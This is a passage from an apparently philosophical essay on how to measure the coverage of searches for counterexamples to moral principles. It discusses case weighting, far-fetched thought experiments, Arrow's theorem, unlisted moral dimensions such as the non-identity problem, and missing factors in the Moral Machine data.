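| Serious harm | 60 | 50 |
| Deception | 39 | 5 |
| Threat of violence | 1 | 50 |

Consider two searches. One consists of the 10,000 missed lunches, which are all plain breaches. The other includes every kind except threats.

| Weighting | Missed lunches | Everything except threats |
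|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each kind | 20% | 80% |
| Frequency | 70% | 99.9% |
| Cost | 1% | 53% |
| Frequency × cost | 17% | 98.8% |

If cases are weighted by frequency, covering the lunch cases counts for a fair amount and missing the threat cases hardly matters. Weighting them by how much harm a mistake would do makes the lunch cases count for almost nothing, and a search that misses only the threat cases has then covered barely half of the total weight.

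Weighting each case by its frequency times the harm of a wrong verdict seems the most sensible choice for someone who wants to prevent harm, but a single disastrous case can outweigh all the others combined. Suppose we add a promise to launch nuclear missiles on command. If one broken promise in ten million is of this kind, and a wrong verdict does a billion units of harm, the case receives 96% of the total weight. If it is only one in a billion, the case receives 19%. Nobody can estimate the frequency of such an event to within a factor of 100, so nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth.

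How serious a case is also depends on moral views. Someone who thinks only suffering matters will rate the missed lunch close to zero, while someone who thinks betraying a friend is bad in itself will rate it higher. If the search is supposed to decide between these two views, its coverage score shouldn't assume that either is right. The searcher can at least report the score under both sets of ratings.

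### Equal weight for everything possible

A philosopher may object that the truth of a principle doesn't depend on how often a case occurs or how serious a mistake about it would be, so every possible case should count equally.

The instruction to count all possibilities equally is hard to follow even for a single dimension, because it doesn't specify a scale. Suppose a principle concerns promises to pay sums between $1 and $10,000, and the searcher has tested sums up to $100. If every dollar counts equally, she has covered 1% of the range. If every tenfold increase counts equally, so that going from $1 to $10 is as large a step as going from $1,000 to $10,000, she has covered 50%.

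Removing the upper limit makes the problem worse, because her share shrinks towards zero on either scale as the largest sum rises. The same would happen to any search that stops at a finite sum. Equal weights work only on a finite list, and the result then depends again on how finely the list is divided.

Possible cases need no weights when the purpose is to test a principle that is meant to hold in all of them. One clear failure refutes such a principle, however rare or trivial the case. The right weighting therefore depends on the principle's intended scope.

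### Guides and standards

Philosophers distinguish between moral principles as *standards*, which explain why acts are right or wrong, and as *guides*, which people can usefully follow when deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is useless as advice, whereas "Have a diversified portfolio" is good advice that doesn't explain what success is.

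Many utilitarians regard their principle only as a standard for judging acts. They think the best act is the one that produces the most happiness, but that people will usually do better by following ordinary rules than by trying to calculate. Kant seems to have wanted his basic principle to be both a standard and a guide for deciding what to do.

Our principle about promises could be either. As a guide, it is for people like Maya, who has to decide on a Friday morning whether to get out of bed. We can judge a guide by how often and how badly it misleads people, so it makes sense to weight cases by their frequency and the harm a mistake would do. With the made-up numbers above, a guide that fails only under threats of violence misleads people in one broken promise out of 1,000. Its author might reasonably leave out a clause about threats if it would make the guide harder to remember, though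 the serious harm from those errors is a reason to include it.

As a standard, the principle specifies what makes breaking a promise wrong. Daniel's case then refutes it even if only one person has ever made a promise to a robber, because the principle is not a claim about what usually happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it plausible that a moral law could hold even if nobody existed to obey or break it, a situation in which every case would have a frequency of zero.

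Some principles fall in between. "Other things equal, breaking a promise is wrong" allows for exceptions without listing them, so a single case like Daniel's doesn't refute it. A searcher should ask its author when other things count as equal before testing it. Otherwise the author can dismiss any counterexample as a case in which other things weren't equal.

### The dispute over far-fetched cases

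A searcher may use far-fetched cases, such as ones with ray guns or talking aliens, to test a standard that is meant to hold in every possible case, but philosophers disagree about whether she should.

Elster (2011), in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, considers two arguments against using outlandish cases. One is that moral principles exist to guide action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. Elster thinks this argument has an important flaw. It also has little force against using such cases to test standards, which are meant to explain rather than guide.

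The other argument, which Elster finds plausible, is that we can't imagine far-fetched cases properly. Our moral competence may well extend to strange worlds, but we can't apply it to a case we have failed to imagine.

An example from Derek Parfit shows how this can happen. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit expected readers to find this preference irrational, and many do. *Fanciful Examples* (Stoner and Swartwood 2017) describes Sharon Street's reply, which is to think through what the man's life would be like. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone, and he finds that his earlier self has scheduled all his suffering for that day. He would try to rebel against those plans. Readers who quickly judged him irrational had not properly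 imagined this, and once they do, it is no longer clear whether he is one man with an irrational preference or something more like two people in conflict.

Stoner and Swartwood nevertheless defend far-fetched cases, which can be easier to imagine than real ones. In one of their cases, a seven-legged alien with a snout lands on Earth and asks the way to the library. Readers easily judge that you may not kill and eat it to find out how it tastes, and this judgment counts against the principle that only members of our own species matter morally. Most Americans today would find it hard to imagine the perspective of someone born into slavery, though millions of real people were.

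They propose three tests for any case, strange or ordinary. Most readers must reach a definite verdict, they must still trust that verdict after some reflection, and the verdict must really conflict with the principle. A searcher could apply these tests to her own cases and count only those that pass. Elster could reply that strange cases will fail the second test more often, since a reader may feel sure of a verdict without noticing what she has failed to imagine. That seems likely, and it is a good reason to ask judges to describe what living through the case would be like before they give a verdict, but it doesn't justify excluding strange cases in advance.

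The most serious objection applies to all imaginary cases, including dull ones. In *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, Dancy (1985) asks how a verdict on an imaginary case could tell us anything about a real one. One of his examples is an argument about the Elgin Marbles, the ancient Greek sculptures in the British Museum. Suppose a dishonest trustee sells a collector part of an orphan's estate for too little and keeps the money. When the orphan grows up, the collector surely has some obligation to return the property. So, the argument goes, Britain should return the sculptures to Greece.

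*Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (Jackson 2016) reconstructs Dancy's objection in two steps. First, the orphan story is a sketch, and the real dispute has many features that the sketch leaves open, any of which might change the importance of the features the two cases share. Second, we could rule this out only if we knew that the real case had the same relevant features and no others, but then we would already know everything that mattered about the real case and wouldn't need the orphan story.

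Dancy concludes that an imaginary case shows only that a feature *can* matter. An experienced person consults a checklist of such features in each new situation. A searcher with a list of dimensions does much the same.

An imaginary case can still refute a standard despite this objection. To refute "breaking a promise is wrong unless one of three exceptions holds", Daniel's case only has to be possible, because the refutation doesn't depend on carrying its verdict over to another case. Dancy's point has more force when a search finds no counterexamples. Even if a principle gives the right verdict in 1,000 sketches, those verdicts may not carry over to real situations that match the sketches but have other features too.

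Cases are also hard to count because a short description fits many different situations, and each judge fills in the rest for herself. If one judge pictures Daniel as a frightened student and another pictures him as an off-duty policeman with a gun of his own, the search records one case even though they have judged two.

Jackson thinks that even the checklist leaves something out. In the Bible, King David sleeps with Bathsheba and sends her husband Uriah to die in battle. The prophet Nathan then tells him about a rich man who has many sheep but takes a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David is furious with the rich man, and Nathan tells him, "You are the man!" David already knew that he was powerful and Uriah was not, but the story changed how he saw those facts. A coverage measure based on features might treat Nathan's story as a duplicate of David's own conduct, even though the story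 changed his verdict.

People can also use a good counterexample against the wrong claim. In the "ticking bomb" case, torturing a prisoner is the only way to find a bomb and will certainly save thousands of lives. Many people judge that torture would be permissible in this case. Henry Shue objects that such cases add features that reality lacks, like certainty, and leave out its complications. Real interrogators seldom know that they have the right suspect, and torture doesn't produce reliable testimony.

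Stoner and Swartwood reply that the ticking bomb case still refutes the claim that torture is always wrong in principle, but not the claim that it is very likely to be wrong in practice. Shue has come to a similar view. He once wrote that "artificial cases make bad ethics", but later limited the warning to basing institutions on them. Joseph Spino, in *Defusing Dangers of Imaginary Cases* (2012), also argues that the ticking bomb has no value as a counterexample to policies against torture, though he thinks such cases still have an important role. According to Jackson, Spino adds a useful warning that if an imaginary case is much easier to judge than the real one, the two may differ in some way that matters.

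Far-fetched cases should count when the principle being tested is meant as a standard, if the verdicts on them survive reflection. They should count for very little when it is meant as a guide or a policy, because hardly anyone will ever face them. A searcher who doesn't know what her principle is meant to be can report coverage of ordinary and far-fetched cases separately.

### Spaces that a computer can search completely

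In some parts of ethics and political theory, the cases are mathematical objects and a computer can check all of them. The best examples come from *social choice theory*, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a group decision.

Kenneth Arrow proved the field's most famous theorem around 1950. Each voter ranks a set of options from best to worst, and a rule turns these rankings into one ranking for the group. Arrow asked for a rule that meets three conditions:

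- Unanimity: if every voter ranks $x$ above $y$, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No dictator: no single voter always gets their way.

He proved that no rule meets all three if there are at least two voters and three options.

*Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin, 2009) uses a computer to check the smallest version of Arrow's theorem, with two voters and three options. Each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 36 cases. A rule assigns one of six group rankings to each case, so there are $6^{36}$ possible rules, or about $10^{28}$. These are far too many to try one by one, but the theorem's conditions quickly eliminate nearly all of them.

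Independence lets us treat each pair of options separately. Unanimity settles the group's ranking of a pair unless the voters disagree, which can happen in two ways. Three pairs with two open choices each give $2^6 = 64$ candidates. Of these, 62 produce a cycle instead of a ranking in at least one case. For example, suppose voter 2 decides between $b$ and $c$, and voter 1 decides the other two pairs. If voter 1 ranks the options $c, a, b$ and voter 2 ranks them $b, c, a$, the group puts $a$ above $b$, $b$ above $c$, and $c$ above $a$. The other two candidates each copy one voter's ranking, so that voter is a dictator.

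The computer check covers every case with two voters and three options, but real elections are larger. Tang and Lin extended the result with an *induction lemma*. They proved that if some rule met all three conditions for a larger election, we could cut it down to a rule that meets them with one voter or one option fewer. To remove an option, for instance, we can have every voter rank it last, apply the larger rule, and delete that option from the result. The difficult part is showing that at least one way of cutting the rule down doesn't create a dictator. Repeating the step would eventually give a rule for two voters and three options, which the computer check has ruled out, so no such rule exists for any larger election either.

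Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, studied how to rank sets of outcomes when one outcome from the set will happen and you can't control which. They proved that if principles of a certain logical form conflict for some small number of outcomes, they also conflict for every larger number. This general result replaced the separate lemma for each theorem. A computer then searched for conflicts among 20 principles from the literature and found 84 impossibility theorems, some of them new.

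The extension works in only one direction, so showing that there is no conflict at any size takes a separate proof. For example, under one of the principles studied, adding an outcome better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Under another, if one set is better than a second, adding the same new outcome to both doesn't reverse their order. With five outcomes, all 31 non-empty sets can be ranked so that both principles hold, but with six outcomes and 63 sets, no such ranking exists. Someone who checked every case up to five outcomes would have found no conflict and might have concluded that there was none.

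Complete coverage within a model is still a great advantage. It needs no weights, because a search that covers every case scores 100% however we weight them. The computer also doesn't need moral intuitions, since it only has to find contradictions. But finding a contradiction doesn't settle which principle to give up. Someone who accepts Arrow's theorem still has to decide whether independence matters more than unanimity.

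The model may also leave out something important, because Arrow's rules use only rankings and ignore how strongly people feel. If each voter instead scored every option on a common scale, adding up the scores would satisfy close counterparts of all three conditions. No search through the 36 cases can settle whether people's feelings can be compared on a common scale, because that is a question about people.

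The rankings also don't record why the voters submitted them. Suppose two sisters are choosing between the beach, the mountains and the city, and the younger one ranks the beach first because she loves it. In another family, the younger sister ranks the beach first because her sister has threatened to hurt her. If the two families' rankings are the same, the computer counts them as one case.

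## Why no measure can count a dimension that nobody has listed

An *unlisted dimension* is a morally relevant dimension missing from the taxonomy in use. A coverage figure cannot reveal one. Anyone who has read the stories of the two families can see what their rankings omit, but a searcher has no fuller story to compare with their own list.

### The argument

1. A coverage figure depends only on a list of items, the weights of those items, and the labels that the tested cases receive.
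2. The labels record nothing about a dimension that is not on the list.
3. A search may hold an unlisted dimension fixed, so that every tested case has the same value on it.
4. If the dimension never varies, the verdicts on the tested cases are the same whether or not another value would have changed them.
5. So the figure and the verdicts look the same whether or not the unlisted dimension matters, and neither can reveal the gap.

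Nobody threatens anyone in the five cases about Maya and Tom that satisfied MC/DC. The promise principle gets all five right, and the cases score 100%, whether a threat cancels a promise completely or has no effect on whether it binds.

Measuring the distance between texts requires no list of dimensions, but it can still miss a dimension that nobody has listed. If no text in the pool involves a threat, the covering radius is the same whether or not threats matter.

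Estimates of how many kinds of case a search has missed depend on someone recognising a new kind when it turns up. Suppose one case in 20 involves a threat, and the judge files all of these under "reluctant promise", together with cases of nagging. That kind soon has dozens of examples, so the threats add nothing to the number of kinds seen once, on which the Good-Turing estimate is based. A judge who was free to invent labels might create one for threats, but the dimension would then be listed.

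A searcher may still find the gap in other ways, such as asking people from different backgrounds to judge her cases, but her coverage figure gives her no reason to try them.

### What an unlisted dimension costs

Suppose a searcher lists $k$ yes/no dimensions and tests all $2^k$ cells. Another $m$ yes/no dimensions also matter, but they are not on her list and never varied in her cases. The complete list would have $2^{k+m}$ cells, so

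$$\text{true cell coverage} = \frac{2^k}{2^{k+m}} = \frac{1}{2^m}$$

Each unlisted dimension halves the true figure, and one with more than two values reduces it further.

For the promise principle, $k$ is 4, so a thorough search covers 16 cells. Suppose five other facts about a promise can also change the verdict: whether the promiser made it under threat, whether the promisee is a child, whether the promise is decades old, whether a third person has relied on it, and whether the promiser owes the promisee for a past kindness. If the answer to all five is "no" in every case searched, the search has covered only 16 of 512 cells, or about 3%, even though its measured coverage is 100%.

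Less demanding measures lose less:

| Measure | Reported coverage | True coverage with five unlisted dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 100% | 72% |
| Pairs of values | 100% | 51% |
| Cells | 100% | 3% |

The middle row is based on the 144 pairwise combinations among all nine dimensions. The search covers all 24 combinations among the four listed dimensions, 40 of the 80 that pair a listed dimension with an unlisted one, and 10 of the 40 among the five unlisted dimensions.

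All three rows give every item equal weight. If the searcher weighted cells by frequency, and each of the five untested values occurred independently in 1% of broken promises, her true coverage would be $0.99^5$, or about 95%. That might be good enough for a guide to everyday conduct. But she can't look up the frequency of something she has never thought of, and she doesn't know $m$ either. With equal weights, her true cell coverage could be anywhere from almost zero up to the figure she reports.

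### A dimension that philosophers overlooked

Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*, which he set out at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a good example of a dimension that almost nobody had listed. Imagine a philosopher in 1950 who wants to test this principle:

> The effects of an act can make it wrong only if they leave someone worse off than that person would otherwise have been.

She lists four yes/no dimensions: whether the act causes someone serious hardship, whether the agent foresees this effect, whether the person affected consents, and whether the agent gains. She then writes a case for each of the 16 cells. In one, a factory owner saves money by dumping poison, knowing that it will make his neighbour's daughter ill. The dumping leaves the daughter worse off, so the principle allows that its effects make it wrong. None of the other 15 cases is a counterexample either,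 and her cell coverage is 100%.

In one of Parfit's cases, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a baby. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start in life, which will always affect him, though his life will still be worth living. If she had waited several years, she could have given her child a much better start.

But that child would have come from a different egg and sperm, so he would have been a different person from her son. Her choice did not make her son worse off, because otherwise he would never have existed. According to the principle, the effects of the girl's choice therefore can't make it wrong. Yet many people think there is an objection to her choice, and that it concerns the kind of life she gives her child.

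Some philosophers keep the principle and deny that there is any such objection, so the counterexample is disputed. But a defender of the principle still has to take a position on the case, and the philosopher in 1950 would not have known there was one to take. On her list, the girl's choice counts as a duplicate of the poisoning because both have the same labels: serious hardship, foreseen, without consent, and the agent gets what she wants.

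The missing dimension is whether the act determines who will exist. Neither Ross's list of duties nor Gert's ten questions includes it. It is easy to overlook because in most cases that philosophers discuss, the act doesn't affect who will exist. The patients in Foot's case exist whatever the doctor does, and Tom exists whether or not Maya drives him to the airport. Once the philosopher adds the dimension, she has 32 cells and her score drops to 50%, although none of her cases has changed.

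### Words whose rules run out

Perhaps a searcher could keep adding dimensions until none were left. Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* gives an example of the kind of list the searcher would have to complete. In this example, a promise always gives you a reason to keep it if you knew what you were agreeing to, nobody forced you, keeping it isn't itself wrong, and the promisee hasn't released you. Väyrynen then leaves a blank for any further conditions, and it is unclear whether anyone could fill it in.

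In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to think that we can't list every relevant dimension in advance, even for ordinary words. Suppose what seems to be a cat next door later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our rules for using the word "cat" don't settle whether it is still one, because nobody who learned them had such an animal in mind. According to Margalit's summary of the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can fix how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, since we cannot envisage them all. Waismann's German phrase for this translates as "the porosity of concepts". According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English name, *open texture*.

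Open texture differs from vagueness. "Serious harm" is vague, but a searcher can make it more precise by ruling that a lost day's pay doesn't count. *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* states that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. However many rules we add, an unforeseen situation may arise that none of them covers.

This applies to the labels in a moral search. Suppose a machine turns Tom into two identical men, and one of them texts Maya that she needn't come while the other waits at the kerb with his suitcase. Our use of the word "release" doesn't determine whether the promisee has released her, so a coder couldn't label the case. A searcher therefore can't be sure that even the dimensions she has listed are complete.

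Whether there are further dimensions is a separate question. *The Exception Proves the Rule* (Holton, 2010) discusses an example from H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher who made open texture famous in law. You promise to visit a friend, but when the day comes, keeping the promise would mean neglecting someone who is dangerously ill. You may break the promise, but Holton points out that it can still be a perfectly clear example of a promise. Unclear words therefore don't explain why moral rules have exceptions.

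There may also be no fact about whether the giant animal is a cat until we decide how to extend the word, whereas someone who points out that a gun matters to Daniel's promise seems to have noticed something that already mattered. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating claims about meaning from claims about what we can know. Only the claim about knowledge carries over easily to moral dimensions. A searcher who can't imagine every situation can't rule out one with a relevant feature she has never considered. That is a reason to doubt that her list is complete, but it doesn't show that anything is missing.

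### "That's it"

Richard Holton has defended a stronger view, that no finite list could be complete. His half of the debate in *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002) introduces *principled particularism*, the view that every true moral verdict follows from some true principle together with the facts, but no finite set of principles yields all the true verdicts. The two claims are compatible, just as every number has a larger one although no number is larger than all the others. Holton compares ethics with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic, and nobody concludes that arithmetic is arbitrary or impossible to learn.

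Holton argues that we can always think of a further fact that would reverse a verdict. Killing is wrong, but killing in self-defence is permissible, unless it was unnecessary for the defence. Perhaps the killer didn't realise that it was unnecessary, but he would have known if he had taken due care. If there is always a further fact like this, any finite set of principles will get some case wrong or leave it undecided.

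The same reasoning seems to make moral arguments impossible. In a valid argument, the conclusion must still follow when someone adds another premise. If a new fact can always reverse a verdict, it looks as though the verdict never followed from the old facts. Holton solves this by adding a clause that he calls "That's it":

1. This is a killing.
2. If something is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
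3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

The third line means that no other true principle, together with the actual facts, overturns the argument. If the killing was in self-defence, the third line is false and the argument fails. If it wasn't, and nothing else excuses it, the argument succeeds. Holton thinks it doesn't matter that self-defence would have changed the verdict, because that is only a hypothetical.

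A searcher can't use this defence, because hypotheticals are what she is worried about. When she says "that's it" about her list of dimensions, she makes a claim about every case to which the principle applies, so she needs much more evidence than a judge who says it about the facts of one killing. Holton concedes that if there are infinitely many principles and facts, we can't be certain of the clause even for one case.

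Still, Holton's argument doesn't prove that the list of dimensions is endless. His conclusion requires infinitely many relevant considerations, and he shows that it isn't enough for a consideration's effect to vary from case to case. Adding alkaline material to a worm compost heap helps the worms if the heap is too acidic and harms them if it is already alkaline, but a few principles about acidity, volume and worms cover every case. In the later paper, Holton says that our best evidence that every moral rule has exceptions is that people have found exceptions to the rules proposed so far, and he calls it dogmatic to insist that no exceptionless rule exists.

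A short list of dimensions can also produce a long series of exceptions. The steps in the self-defence example mostly concern what the killer needed to do, what he believed, and how careful he was. If there were finitely many dimensions, each with finitely many values, there would be finitely many cells, and one principle per cell would cover them all.

### Whether limited minds need a limited list

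The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that the list must be finite, because otherwise people couldn't know what they plainly know about right and wrong. Whether an act is wrong depends on its other features. To know that Maya acts wrongly by staying in bed, you have to be sensitive to whatever makes it wrong and whatever might excuse her, and people can check only a limited number of things.

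As it stands, this argument shows at most that each case we can judge has a limited number of relevant features. The total across all cases could still be unlimited, just as there is no limit to the number of different English sentences even though each one we understand has a limited number of words.

McKeever and Ridge try to close this gap with the idea of a person of *practical wisdom*, someone who reliably knows what is right in a wide range of situations. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (Leibowitz, 2014) describes their example of Wanda, a wise woman who visits an entirely alien culture. They claim that if Wanda learns all the non-moral facts about the place, she should be able to judge what people do there. They think the best explanation is that she already knows every kind of consideration that could matter and how these interact.

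Leibowitz replies that ordinary people know that some acts are wrong without having this checklist. So there must be another way to acquire moral knowledge, and wise people may simply be better at it. Similarly, we know that some acts are dangerous without listing everything that can make one dangerous.

Leibowitz suggests that moral judgement may be more like a skill. A good off-road motorcyclist can handle terrain somewhat different from what she is used to, but she would need time to practise on very strange terrain. Leibowitz imagines Wendy, who judges as well as Wanda at home and in places somewhat like home, but can't form any moral judgement in a radically alien place. It would be odd to say that Wendy isn't wise. If she is, practical wisdom doesn't require a complete list.

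Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, adds that McKeever and Ridge don't apply their own reasoning to knowledge in general. They accept that almost anything could turn out to be evidence against a belief. You can know from the station clock that it is noon, even though you couldn't list everything that might have shown the clock was wrong. If knowing the time doesn't require a short list of possible defeaters, it isn't clear why knowing that Maya acts wrongly should. But Schroeder thinks their case is stronger when they turn to fiction, where readers judge acts in circumstances far from their own. Väyrynen separately notes that someone still has to explain why the limits of human knowledge should limit how complicated the moral facts are.

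These replies seem right about moral knowledge, but they don't show that the list is infinite. Either answer helps a searcher less than one might expect. If McKeever and Ridge are right, a finite and fairly short list exists, but they don't claim to have written it down. *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program* (Leibowitz 2009) quotes Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's suggestion that defenders of a principle could keep adding exceptions "until no more are needed". Perhaps they could, but they couldn't tell from the lack of known counterexamples whether they had added the last exception or still had one to find.

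### The planet Vulcan

Scientists have often been in this position, which the philosopher Kyle Stanford called the *problem of unconceived alternatives* in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Stanford used historical cases to argue that they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, thought that the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles that passed to the offspring. He apparently never considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford concluded that today's theories probably also have good alternatives that nobody has thought of.

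The history of explanations for Mercury's orbit, which Leibowitz recounts for a different purpose, illustrates the problem. In the 1840s the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained the odd motion of Uranus by proposing that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune where he had predicted. Mercury's motion was odd too, so in 1859 he proposed another unseen mass, between Mercury and the Sun. People reported sightings of this planet, which they called Vulcan, but every prediction of its position failed. In 1894 another astronomer proposed changing Newton's law of gravitation so that the force fell with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2.

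In 1874 Le Verrier wrote that there was "without a doubt" unknown matter near Mercury. A careful astronomer in 1900, trying to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, might have listed an unseen mass, a slightly different exponent in the law of gravity, and faulty observations, and tested all three. The list would not have included the explanation Einstein gave in 1915 with the general theory of relativity.

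The main objection to Stanford's argument, made by Michael Devitt and others, is that past failures may be a poor guide to the present. There are now many more scientists, with better instruments and methods, and they already know the alternatives their predecessors missed. Stanford has replied that peer review and competition for research grants may discourage the unusual ideas that science would need.

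The objection has some force in ethics too. Philosophers now know about the non-identity problem, so a list made today can include whether an act determines who will exist. People have also had thousands of years to notice what matters about breaking promises. An unlisted dimension is more likely to appear when a new technology makes unfamiliar acts possible.

Astronomers knew for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit disagreed with the accepted theory before anyone could explain why. But a moral search that holds a dimension fixed produces no such discrepancy. The historical argument is therefore a good reason to expect that some lists are incomplete, but we can't infer from a few past discoveries how many dimensions a particular list lacks.

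### Theories that close the list

A utilitarian might answer that the list of dimensions has only one entry. If the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, then consent, promises and threats matter only through their effects on happiness. Leibowitz calls such theories *monist* because they hold that only one property matters in its own right. A searcher who accepts utilitarianism needs only one dimension, "Does this act produce the most happiness available?", and two cases, one for each answer, will give her full coverage.

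The utilitarian's list, whose one question is whether an act produces the most happiness, is complete only if utilitarianism is true, and a counterexample search is one way to find out whether it is. Foot describes a doctor who saves five patients with a drug in one case and by killing a sixth for the organs in another. If both acts produce the most happiness, both get the answer "yes", so the transplant counts as a duplicate of the drug. A searcher using this list would have no reason to try the best-known counterexample to the principle she was testing.

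Other theories imply a complete list with a different entry. Schroeder discusses a form of divine command theory on which every wrong act is wrong because God has commanded us not to do it. Its one dimension would be whether God has forbidden the act. The two lists can't both be complete, and a 100% score on one is no evidence that it is the right list rather than the other.

Even a utilitarian needs a version of "That's it". Holton observes that a list of the pleasures and pains an act will cause doesn't settle whether the act is right. You also have to know that the list is complete and that you have considered every available act. To conclude that no other act is right, you need the further premise that the utilitarian principle is the only relevant one.

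If good independent arguments make someone 60% confident that utilitarianism is true, she can be at least 60% confident that its list of dimensions is complete. That confidence comes from the arguments, and covering the list's two cells adds nothing to it.

### When a dimension varies by accident

The third premise is only that a search *may* hold an unlisted dimension fixed. Stories contain many details that nobody asked for, and some might matter. For example, a language model asked for a story about a plain breach of promise might include a threat.

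How much this helps depends on how often it happens and in which cells. Suppose one story in 20 includes a threat, whatever the cell. A search with one case in each of the promise principle's 16 cells has about a 56% chance of including a threat. But a threat exposes the missing exception only in a plain breach, where no listed exception excuses the promiser. The one case in that cell has a 5% chance of including a threat. If the searcher instead writes 1,000 cases, spread evenly over the cells, about 62 are plain breaches, and the chance that at least one of those includes a threat rises to 96%. If only one story in 1,000 includes a threat, the same 1,000-case search has a 6% chance of exposing the exception.

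Accidental variation is therefore a reason to write many cases per cell with varied backgrounds, even though the extra cases don't raise the coverage score. It helps least when the same person writes the list and the cases, since someone who never thinks of threats will probably leave them out of both. It also helps only with finding counterexamples, not with measuring coverage, because the coverage figure is 100% whether the 62 stories include three threats or none.

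When a search produces an important case by accident, the judge also has to notice why it matters. Suppose the philosopher in 1950 had included a case in which a government buries dangerous waste, which leaks 300 years later and makes thousands of people ill. Parfit used a very similar case. Over three centuries, a large change in policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so those thousands of people might never have existed if the government had chosen differently. If so, the policy didn't leave them worse off, and the principle implies that making them ill can't be what made it wrong. But the philosopher would probably have assumed that the same people would otherwise have been healthy. She would have recorded that the principle could condemn the policy, agreed that the policy was wrong, and gone on to the next case.

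## Signs that a dimension is missing

A searcher whose coverage is 100% can still look for evidence that her list of dimensions is incomplete. She can compare verdicts within a cell, compare her list with someone else's, or ask readers what matters in a story she didn't write. These methods sometimes expose an unlisted dimension, but they can't show that no others remain.

### Same labels, different verdicts

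If the listed dimensions settled every verdict, two cases in the same cell would always get the same one. Maya, who stays in bed because she would rather sleep, and Daniel, who never pays the robber, belong in the same cell, yet most people think only Maya acts wrongly. Unless somebody has made a mistake, the verdict must also depend on a fact that isn't on the list.

A searcher looking for such pairs needs many cases in each cell and verdicts from judges who haven't seen the principle. Suppose 62 of her cases are plain breaches, and three of those involve threats. The judges call those three permissible and the other 59 wrong. She compares the two groups and notices the threats. She then tests whether the threats explain the different verdicts by adding a threat to some ordinary cases and removing it from Daniel's.

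That test is necessary because verdicts also differ for bad reasons. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short unrelated passages, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral dilemmas. In dilemmas without a clear answer, the passages changed the probability that a model would choose a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In a test on everyday situations, the unpleasant passages made Gemma 3 4B, a small model, 48 percentage points more likely to call an act wrong.

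Shaw and colleagues gave these passages to four models, none of them recent and three of them very small. But a searcher who relied on a judge like Gemma would find conflicting verdicts in many cells and might conclude that smells matter morally. She should collect each verdict several times from different judges, and keep a candidate feature only if changing it also changes the verdict in new cases.

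### Missing factors in the Moral Machine data

A computer can search millions of cases, too many for anyone to read side by side, and find the ones worth reading. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) does this with data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about a self-driving car that must kill one of two groups. Its designers collected about forty million decisions from people in over 200 countries. The dilemmas differ in which of 20 types of character are in each group (such as a girl, a female doctor, a criminal or a dog), which group the car will hit unless it swerves, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

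Agrawal and colleagues took the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. They began with a simple model that gives each side a value:

$$V = \sum_k n_k w_k + \sum_j c_j z_j, \qquad P(\text{save left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{V_R - V_L}}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of characters of type $k$ on that side, and $w_k$ is the value of each one. $z_j$ is 1 if moral principle $j$ applies to that side and 0 if it doesn't, and $c_j$ is the principle's weight. $V_L$ and $V_R$ are the values of the left and right sides. At first the model had only two principles, a penalty if saving the side required the car to swerve and a penalty if its pedestrians were crossing illegally.

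A neural network trained on the same dilemmas could learn almost any combination of the facts, but it gave no explanation for its predictions. On dilemmas not used to train either model, the simple model predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly and the network 76.8%. Where their predictions were far apart, the simple model was probably missing something.

It may seem more natural to compare the simple model with people's actual decisions. The trouble is noise. Let $f(x)$ be people's true tendency in dilemma $x$, $g(x)$ the simple model's prediction, and $y$ the observed result, which equals $f(x)$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

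$$E\left[(y-g(x))^2\right] = E\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right] + \sigma^2$$

With enough dilemmas, the largest gaps between the simple model's predictions and the data mostly reflect noise. Comparing the simple model with the network instead of the data replaces the noise term $\sigma^2$ with terms for the network's own errors, which shrink as the dataset grows.

The largest gap in the raw data was almost certainly a fluke, not a sign of a missing dimension. In one dilemma, 99% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans, and the network predicted 17% for this dilemma.

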